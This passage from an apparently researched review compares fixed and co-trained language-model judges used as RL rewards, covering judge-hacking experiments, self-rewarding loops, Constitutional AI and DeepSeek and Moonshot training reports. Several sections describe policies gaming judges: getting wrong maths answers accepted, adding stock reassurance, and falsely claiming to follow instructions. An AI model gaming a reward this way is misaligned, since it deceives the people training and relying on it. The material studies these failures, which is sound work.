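When Zhou used the hidden-answer version as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat. The method also needs a judge that can solve the task. On the programming problems, having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which mostly wrote wrong solutions itself.

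GSM8K suits this method especially well because every problem has one correct number and a program can check whether two numbers match. If the task is to write to a professor about a late essay, the judge can write its own email first, but a better email from the policy won't match it. Accepting only similar emails would reward the policy for imitating the judge, much as a likelihood reward does. Programming tasks share part of this difficulty because two correct programs can look very different. The judge therefore still had to decide whether the policy's program was right, and a gap of 0.23 remained.

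Zhou suggests that for open-ended tasks, the judge could commit to criteria before reading the response, but has not tested this. This would stop the judge from inventing criteria to suit a response. The judge would still have to read the response to decide whether it meets a criterion such as taking responsibility, and a persuasive response could mislead the judge.

### Twelve pairings of judge and policy

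*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used judges that were separate from the policies and whose weights never changed. Two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, were trained on GSM8K against eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 pairings. The reward was the judge's rescaled Yes/No verdict on whether the final answer was correct, with no drift penalty.

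In all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded the judge's acceptance rate, the judge accepted a larger share of solutions as training went on. But no pairing raised the policy's average accuracy on unseen problems by more than 0.04. One judge accepted a solution in which the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

The judge isn't always the reason a policy fails to improve. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), but the smaller one gained only 0.022 (−0.015 to 0.059), which could be due to chance. A run can also look more successful in its training logs than it is. In two pairings that Wang checked, accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 0.13 and 0.23 within 50 steps, while accuracy on the policy's most probable answers hardly changed. The policy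 had become more consistent, the sharpening that Huang's group describes, without getting better at mathematics.

Wang's main question was whether reward hacking depends on the judge's skill or on how far the judge's skill exceeds the policy's. Skill here is the probability that the judge, before training, scores a correct solution above a wrong one. The skill gap compares this with the policy's starting accuracy:

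skill gap = log(skill / (1 − skill)) − log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

The outcome is the share of the judge's remaining resistance that training removed, averaged over steps 101 to 150:

depth of hacking = (later false-positive rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate)

With the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, the false-positive rate rose from 0.16 to 0.47, and the depth was 0.31 / 0.84, or about 0.37. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, the rate rose from 0.43 to 0.99, and the depth was 0.99.

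| Rank correlation with the depth of hacking | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's skill | −0.69 | −0.94 to −0.14 |
| Skill gap | −0.30 | −0.80 to 0.34 |
| Difference between the two | −0.38 | −0.95 to 0.00 |

More skilled judges lost less accuracy as training went on, and this correlation is clearly different from zero, while the correlation for the skill gap is not. These 12 pairings can't establish that skill matters and the gap doesn't, because the interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero. The two measures also overlap heavily. With only two policies, the skill gap is the judge's skill on a different scale, minus one of two constants.

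A comparison that Wang had specified in advance is more informative. The skill gap is larger between the small policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge than between the bigger policy and a 7-billion-parameter judge. The judge in the first pairing reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps, while the judge in the second took 90, or 3.5 times as long (97.5% interval roughly 2.4 to 5). If a larger gap protected the judge, the first pairing should have taken at least as long as the second.

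All but one of the judges were at least as large as the policy, and the exception solved problems about as well as its policy did. The results therefore don't settle what happens when the policy is clearly more capable than the judge. Wang cites work in which making such a judge even weaker sped up reward hacking, but a weaker judge is both less skilled and further behind the policy, and either could be the cause.

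Size alone is a poor guide to choosing a judge. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, ended at depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 with the same policy. Their initial skill was 0.89, 0.84 and 0.83, so judges with almost equal test scores before training can end at very different depths.

Wang's weakest judges also show that accuracy before training can't be used to set the ceiling on the gap. The smaller policy's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.02 when it was trained against the 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, which accepted practically everything. The gap was 0.98, far above the ceiling of 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 that starting accuracy would imply. Zhou could use starting accuracy only because accuracy stayed flat in those runs.

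### Judges that learn along with the policy

If a fixed judge becomes less accurate as the policy changes, updating the judge seems a natural solution. Yuan, Pang and colleagues proposed this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), when the usual reward was a frozen model trained on human preferences. They argued that a frozen reward model limits the policy because it can't improve during training. In their method, one model writes the responses and judges them, and each round of training changes how it does both.

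"Self-Rewarding Language Models" fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and rated each response three times out of 5, with one point each for criteria such as relevance and clarity. The responses with the highest and lowest average ratings formed a training pair for direct preference optimization (DPO). In the second round, the model trained in the first round gave the ratings.

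In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that GPT-4 scores, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round of training and 20.4% after two. It also became a better judge, with ratings that agreed more closely with human rankings. But it had already been trained to judge on 1,630 examples selected to agree with human rankings. The researchers found no improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning, and concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

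Later work found that the learning signal in this loop fades. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score the pairs that Llama-3.1-8B created over several rounds. The score gap between the preferred and rejected responses shrank ninefold. DPO pushes the model towards one response and away from the other, so when the two are nearly the same, the pushes cancel. To widen the gap, they took the rejected response from the original model whenever it had written something worse, and looked for better preferred responses from a model trained one step ahead. With about the same computation, this method had a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding.

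This problem arises because the policy's responses become more alike, so keeping the judge fixed wouldn't prevent it. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation would only hide it.

### How a wrong label spreads

A co-trained judge's mistakes can also cause further mistakes. The judge shares its weights with the policy, so training on a wrong verdict changes the judge that labels the next round. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from the ordinary harm of training on wrong labels.

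Self-reward fidelity measures the judge's accuracy. For verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe", it is the share of the model's current responses on which the judge agrees with a reference judge, here GPT-5. Unlike a benchmark with stored responses, it uses new responses as the policy changes, but this requires reference verdicts throughout training.

Llama-3.1-8B began with a fidelity of 84.8% on safety questions. Zhu and colleagues lowered this by flipping some of its correct verdicts in the first round, then applied the same first update in two runs. From the second round on, the policy judged its own responses in one run, and a saved copy of the original model judged the policy's responses in the other. They flipped no verdicts after the first round.

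| Agreement in the first round | Further change in quality, co-trained judge (points) | Further change in quality, fixed judge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | −1.6 | between −0.1 and 0 |
| 76.3% | −7.2 | between −0.1 and 0 |
| 72.1% | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 67.8% | −9.2 | −0.4 |
| 17.0% | −48.8 | −6.0 |

In the 72.1% row, quality fell by 13.3 points over the whole co-trained run, so the update with the wrong labels accounted for only about half a point. The rest of the loss came afterwards, from a judge that this update had changed. The loss at 67.8% was smaller than at 72.1%, so single figures probably vary by several points from run to run.

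Without flipped verdicts, co-training did no harm here, and quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2% and fidelity from 84.8% to 91.1%. The comparison also favours the fixed judge in one respect, because from the second round on it was the original judge, unaffected by the wrong labels. A fixed judge that was wrong from the start would have repeated its mistakes in every round. The experiment shows that a fixed judge doesn't carry a temporary error into later rounds, but it doesn't show that the judge withstands a policy that learns to exploit it.

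A co-trained judge may seem more reliable as it gets worse. The theory of Fu and colleagues implies that repeated rounds of training can make a model more confident in its responses whether or not they are correct. A developer who watches only the model's own scores could therefore miss a collapse.

### Where fixed judges held training back

Two papers from August 2026 suggest the opposite. In *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), one model invents tasks, a second answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The first model gets a higher reward when the second does badly, so the tasks get harder. The judge is a trained reward model, so this is indirect evidence about prompted judges.

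When Qwen3-4B-Base wrote both the tasks and the answers, it improved similarly with a fixed judge and an updated one for three rounds. The fixed-judge run then levelled off, while the updated-judge run kept improving up to the tenth round. The fixed-judge run finished 1.66 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.44 points lower on open-ended ones. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the policy reaching the limit of what the fixed judge can tell apart. The fixed-judge run still achieved about 80% of the total gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones.

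The updated judge learned from pairs of responses ranked by how they were made, not by its own scores. An answer from the model trained to answer ranked above one from the model trained to write tasks, and an answer built up from easier subtasks ranked above one written in a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.8, used as an outside judge, agreed with the first kind of ranking 88% of the time at the start and about 66% later. It agreed with the second kind only 21% of the time in the first round, but about 70% to 80% in later ones. Many of the rankings were therefore wrong, but at least one kind was right more often than not in every round.

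*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge whether a response meets each of several criteria and to explain why. A copy of the model, the checker, reads the explanation and scores it from 0 to 4, and that score is the reward. The checker takes on the newly trained weights after every step.

On 100 prompts with difficult criteria and human-verified verdicts, Qwen3.5-9B was right 60.8% of the time before training. Training with a checker frozen at its starting weights raised accuracy to only 62.7%, while training with a checker that was also updated raised it to 73.7%. Updating the checker helped much less on other tests. On HealthBench, a set of medical responses with physicians' verdicts, the best versions scored 85.0% with the frozen checker and 85.9% with the updated one.

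With a frozen 27-billion-parameter checker, the model reached 73.1% on the difficult criteria, almost the same as with the updated checker. It scored lower on HealthBench, at 79.8%, but slightly higher on two other tests. The frozen 9-billion-parameter checker may therefore have failed largely because it was weak, and not just because it was frozen.

The format of the verdict also mattered. In an earlier version, the judge and the checker both answered "YES" or "NO". Since they shared weights, training that made the judge more likely to answer "YES" also made the checker more likely to do so. The reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70, but accuracy stayed at 0.73. With the 0-to-4 score, the reward rose by a similar amount, and accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.79.

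### How both results can hold

| Experiment | Result with a fixed judge (points) | Result with a changing judge (points) | What changed the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 72.1% agreement, after the first update | −0.1 | −12.8 | Training the policy on the judge's own verdicts |
| Chu and colleagues, checkable tasks | +7.8 | +9.5 | Pairs ordered by how the responses were made |
| Chu and colleagues, open-ended tasks | +6.8 | +11.2 | The same pairs |
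| Liu and colleagues, difficult criteria | +1.9 | +12.9 | Training on the checker's scores, in a separate format |

The fixed judge never collapsed in these experiments, but it never produced the largest gain either. This is expected, because a judge with constant weights can't absorb the policy's mistakes but also can't learn to recognise responses better than those it already understands. The length of the runs also matters, since Zhu and colleagues trained for only three rounds, and in *J-Zero* the fixed judge kept up for that long.

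Updating a judge seems safest when the update adds new information about which responses are better. Chu and colleagues added such information through the way they made their pairs. Zhu and colleagues' judge changed only as a side effect of training on its own verdicts, which gave it no new information. *RECURSE* fits this explanation less well because its rewards used no outside labels. It probably worked because checking a written explanation is easier than reaching the verdict, and because the researchers stopped training in time.

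They chose the stopping point with an index that uses the 100 human-verified prompts:

index = (judge's accuracy + 2 × checker's accuracy) / 3

The checker counts double in the index because training depends on differences between its scores, and a difference can contain the errors of both scores. The index peaked near step 130 of 200. By the end, accuracy on the difficult criteria rose further, from 73.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on the full set fell from 95.3% to 89.7%. The judge's correlation with human ratings of summaries fell from 0.441 to 0.345, below its level before training. Liu and colleagues therefore needed human verdicts to know when to stop training, even though the reward used none of those verdicts.

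## What AI developers report using

Companies that train large models also have to choose between a fixed judge and one that keeps learning. Their papers show them moving from trained scalar reward models to language models that apply written criteria. In most cases, though, they also train those language models to judge, and correct them with human labels or automatic checks. The clearest example of an untrained judge is also the oldest, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, but that judge's verdicts were never used directly as the policy's reward.

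### The pretrained judge in Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. They began with a chat model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model criticised and rewrote its answers according to written principles. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and used the result as the starting policy for reinforcement learning.

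This policy wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. The judge, which the paper calls the feedback model, was usually a pretrained model with no further training. Its prompt contained a few worked examples, the conversation, one of 16 principles picked at random, and the two responses, labelled (A) and (B). One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The prompt ended with "The answer is:", and the researchers rescaled the judge's probabilities for (A) and (B) to sum to one.

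Bai and colleagues trained a reward model, which they call a preference model, on 182,831 of these verdicts and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The policy then learned from that model's scores, not directly from the verdicts.

The paper's main reason for this extra step is to combine the judge's harm labels and people's helpfulness labels into a single score from the preference model. The rest of the training then works exactly as it does with human labels. The step probably also saved computation, because the judge could only compare responses in pairs and the training run used about a million prompts.

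The preference model also averaged the 16 principles, because the judge's prompt included only one of them for each pair of responses. Bai and colleagues found that this made its scores more robust than using the same principle for every label. Getting the same average directly from the judge would take 16 calls per pair.

### How the preference model limited overconfident verdicts

The preference model also let the researchers limit how strongly a verdict affected the policy. Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.80 that response A is better than response B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the preference model fits that label best when A scores log(0.80 / 0.20), or about 1.39, more than B. If the label is only "A is better", a larger gap always fits better, so training on that pair keeps pushing the scores apart. Labels that kept the judge's probabilities gave much better results than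 all-or-nothing labels.

Some runs used a judge that reasoned step by step before answering. As with other written critiques, this left the verdict's probabilities close to 0 or 1. A probability of 0.99 corresponds to a score gap of about 4.6. With β = 1, that gap would make the best policy 99 times as likely to write A as B, if the starting policy was equally likely to write either. Bai and colleagues limited these probabilities to between 0.40 and 0.60, which lowers the ratio to 1.5. Without this limit, the policies learned to give more extreme responses. The disadvantage is that verdicts of 0.65 and 0.99 count the same.

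The judge that reasoned was the helpful chat model, which had already been trained on human preferences, so only the version without reasoning used a judge that had not been trained on preference data.

### How well the pretrained judge worked

Bai and colleagues tested judges on 438 pairs of responses, about half written to be more difficult than an earlier set. A preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels was somewhat better than the largest prompted models, which had 52 billion parameters. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the difference considerably for the larger models, and the trend suggested that even larger models would catch up.

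Crowdworkers rated the trained policies as more harmless than policies trained on human labels for harm. However, the comparison is biased towards Constitutional AI, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer a response that explained its objection over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The human labels came from an earlier period, when labellers tended to reward evasive responses. Part of the difference therefore comes from a change in what people were asked to prefer, not from the quality of the judge.

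Long training also produced reward hacking. Some policies became too harsh, and others added stock reassurance to most answers, such as telling the user "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreactions and informally judged that this helped. The change required no new human labels, but people had to read the outputs to notice the problem.

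Anthropic still uses written principles in training. It says Claude uses the constitution published in January 2026 to create several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. This resembles the 2022 method, but it is unclear from the statement whether the rankings train a separate preference model or reward the policy more directly. Anthropic also trains Claude on the constitution itself, so unlike in 2022, the judge has already been trained on its criteria.

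### DeepSeek-V3's votes

The Chinese company DeepSeek used both programs and a reward model to score DeepSeek-V3's responses during training, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The programs checked answers to some mathematics problems and ran test cases on code. The reward model, trained from earlier versions of V3, scored responses to other questions. If a question had a free-text reference answer, the model checked whether the response matched it. For tasks such as creative writing, its only inputs were the question and the response. Its training data included the reasoning behind each preference and the final score, which DeepSeek says reduced reward hacking on some tasks.

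V3 also judged open-ended responses itself. DeepSeek calls this a Constitutional AI approach, in which the model votes several times and the result serves as feedback. On RewardBench, V3 was right 87.0% of the time with one vote and 89.6% with the majority of six votes, which is about a fifth fewer errors. Accuracy improved most on reasoning, from 84.3% to 89.2%, and stayed at 96.9% on ordinary chat. With one vote, V3 scored close to the best GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet versions tested.

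These figures measure how well V3 judges, not the effect of training on its votes. DeepSeek reports that the feedback significantly improved V3 in subjective evaluations, but doesn't compare this with a run that left the feedback out. DeepSeek also doesn't specify which version of V3 voted, or whether the votes became rewards directly or served as labels for the reward model. The judge could have been an unchanged V3 that was only prompted, but the report doesn't give enough detail to confirm this.

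DeepSeek-V3 had a win rate of 70.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 50.5% for DeepSeek-V2.5. This doesn't establish that the prompted judge helped, because V3 also has almost three times as many parameters and differs in many other ways. GPT-4 Turbo judged the benchmark, so some of the gain may also reflect preferences that language models share.

### Training a general judge

In April 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University published a method for training a judge to write its own criteria (*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*). They first tested whether writing its own criteria helps an untrained judge.

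| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o, hard chat | GPT-4o, precise instructions | Gemma-2-27B, hard chat | Gemma-2-27B, precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No principles | 76.1 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Principles the judge wrote itself | 75.9 | 55.6 | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Filtered principles | 77.8 | 57.5 | 68.0 | 57.3 |

The paper concludes that principles written by the judge itself barely help. That is true in three of the four columns, but Gemma gained almost five points on hard chat. Filtered principles did better in all four columns. To produce them, the researchers had GPT-4o write principles and score responses with them, then kept the ones that led to the labelled answer. This filtering requires labels showing which response is better, so a developer without them couldn't reproduce the bottom row.

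The researchers therefore trained Gemma-2-27B to write good principles. First, the model judged responses with known labels several times. The researchers discarded judgements in which the model chose the wrong response, and any item it always got right. For some items, they told the model the correct choice in advance, but it then sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

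In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the model wrote principles, criticised every response, and scored each one from 1 to 10. It got a reward of 1 if the response labelled best had the highest score, and −1 otherwise. The resulting model, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, is a generative reward model and not a prompted judge, although its output looks much the same as a prompted judge's.

The trained judge can give a finer score by writing several sets of principles, scoring the response under each, and adding up the scores. With eight sets, a response can receive any total from 8 to 80, so ties become less likely. Liu and colleagues also trained a second model, a scalar reward model, to recognise the judge's poor critiques and guide how the scores are combined.

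Published results for other models don't show that a judge needs this training. Across four benchmarks, a prompted GPT-4o averaged 71.3%, slightly above the 70.5% of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the highest-scoring trained reward model in the same list. Training a smaller judge may still be worthwhile for a developer that doesn't want to depend on another company's model.

### Kimi K2's critic

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. The model's launch page describes a "self-judging mechanism" in which K2 acts as its own critic on tasks with no checkable answer, such as writing a research report. The critic compares K2's responses in pairs and ranks them using three sets of criteria.

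The core criteria cover clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. A second set, meant to prevent reward hacking, forbids responses that open by praising the user's question or that explain why they are good. Human annotators wrote a third set for particular kinds of request. Moonshot made some criteria mandatory but let the critic weigh the others against its own preferences, so the written criteria don't fully determine the ranking.

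Moonshot trained K2's critic to judge responses during supervised fine-tuning, using public and internal preference data. It kept updating the critic during reinforcement learning, using K2's latest responses to tasks that have checkable answers. For example, if a program finds one solution correct and another wrong, the critic can learn to rank the correct one higher.

Moonshot expects judgement learned on checkable tasks to carry over to subjective ones. This seems plausible for spotting a false claim in a research report, because finding an error in a calculation takes similar skills. It's less plausible for tone, since knowing whether a calculation is right doesn't help the critic judge whether an apology sounds sincere. The checkable tasks do correct the critic without relying on its own verdicts, so K2's setup is closer to the updated judges that kept improving than to the one that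 collapsed in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

Moonshot also acknowledges that its criteria may make K2 sound more certain than it should, because they discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear answer when a user asks for a recommendation. Better judging alone would not correct this, since even a judge that applied the criteria perfectly would favor such answers.

For requests with precise instructions, Moonshot used programs to check measurable requirements such as length, and a language model to check the rest. It also checked for responses that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction, which could otherwise persuade a judge.

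### Kimi K2.5 and rewards for agents

In February 2026, Moonshot extended the method to agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes generative reward models for chat, coding, search, and the creation of documents or other products. These models assess qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and visual appearance. Where a program can verify the result, their scores supplement the verified reward. For example, a coding agent might get one reward if its program passes the tests and another if the program does what the user wanted.

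Moonshot used several alternative sets of criteria for different kinds of task, partly to make reward hacking harder. Using different criteria may catch faults that a panel of judges with the same criteria could miss. The judges on such a panel can all be misled by the same persuasive answer, as happened in Zhou's audit. But if one model applies all the criteria, it may still misread the same answer under every set.

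The training formula also affects how much the judge's small errors matter. DeepSeek-V3 uses the common algorithm, which subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, while K2.5's algorithm only subtracts the mean. If a judge scores two responses 0.70 and 0.72, V3's formula turns the scores into −1 and 1, while K2.5's turns them into −0.01 and 0.01. So a difference that may be noise has far less influence in K2.5, at least compared with a clear difference on another prompt.

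Moonshot used the older Kimi K2 to check answers to artificially generated visual puzzles when training K2.5. This narrow use is the part of K2.5's training that looks most like a separate prompted judge. K2's weights probably stayed fixed while K2.5 trained, though the paper doesn't state this, and K2 had already learned to judge during its own training. Moonshot has since released a larger model, described in *Kimi K3* (2026), so K2.5's rewards may not reflect Moonshot's current practice.

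### DeepSeek-V4 trains the policy to judge

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the most complete move away from scalar reward models. DeepSeek no longer trains one for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the policy itself evaluates responses against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and writing together. DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify.

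DeepSeek uses a small, varied set of human annotations to help train the judge. It states that this is enough because the model can apply its own reasoning to new tasks, and that the resulting scores are "highly robust". The paper gives no figures to support these claims. Training uses fewer human labels than before, and the judge's weights change throughout.

The judge's influence on the finished model is also indirect, because that model learns from specialist models that judges helped to train rather than from a judge's scores. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, using reinforcement learning with rewards suited to each. A single final model then learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on text that the final model writes. This stage replaces the last round of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for its previous model.

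Yue and colleagues, and Liu and Wang, used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a prompted judge without training it further, but DeepSeek had already trained models in the V4 series to evaluate responses against written criteria. V4-Flash's high benchmark accuracy may partly come from that training, so it is weaker evidence about what prompting alone can achieve. The same probably applies to a growing number of recent models, because companies that train their policies to judge release models that are unusually good at judging.

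### How close these systems come to an unchanged judge

| System | Judge | What the judge reads | Trained to judge? | Do its weights change during policy training? | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Pretrained model | One principle and two responses | No | No | Human labels for helpfulness |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3, by vote | Open-ended responses and extra written guidance | Not stated | Not stated | Programs and a trained reward model |
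| Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 | Criteria and two responses | Yes | Yes | Tasks with checkable answers |
| Kimi K2.5 | Generative reward models | Criteria chosen for the task, and the agent's work | Not stated | Not stated | Verified rewards where available |
| DeepSeek-V4 | The policy | Criteria and the policy's output | Yes | Yes | A small set of human annotations |

Of the five systems in the table, only Constitutional AI clearly used an untrained judge with fixed weights. It is also the only one that turned all of the judge's verdicts into data for a scalar reward model. None clearly used the likelihood of a response as its reward. Where the papers describe the judge's method, the judge gave verdicts, usually based on written criteria.

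The companies' choices therefore support using written criteria more than they support leaving the judge untrained. They may have trained their judges because untrained ones performed badly. But a company that already has preference data and a large training system can train a judge with fairly little extra effort, so it may do this even for a small gain. A developer with neither would need a larger gain to justify the work.

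### What the papers leave out

The missing comparisons make it hard to tell how much any judge contributed. The V3 report shows that adding data from DeepSeek's reasoning model raised DeepSeek-V2.5's accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.6% to 83.2%, but it includes no equivalent test of V3's self-feedback. The K2.5 paper reports that a method for shortening the model's reasoning reduced its token use by 25% to 30% with little effect on performance, but gives no such estimate for its generative reward models.

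Pan and colleagues explain why the finished models' scores can't fill this gap. A higher benchmark score may come from the reward, the training algorithm, the choice and labelling of data, or the way the model samples its responses, and the results are hard to reproduce. Outside researchers usually can't repeat a run of this size with only the judge changed.

Technical papers also describe the system a company decided to release, and they generally don't report failures. DeepSeek and Moonshot may have tried an unchanged judge and found that the policy learned to fool it, or they may never have tried one. Two useful exceptions are the Constitutional AI paper, which reports stock reassurances, and the K2 paper, which reports possible overconfidence. For the later systems, the most informative missing figure is the judge's false-positive rate at the start and end of training, measured on answers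 that people or programs have checked separately.
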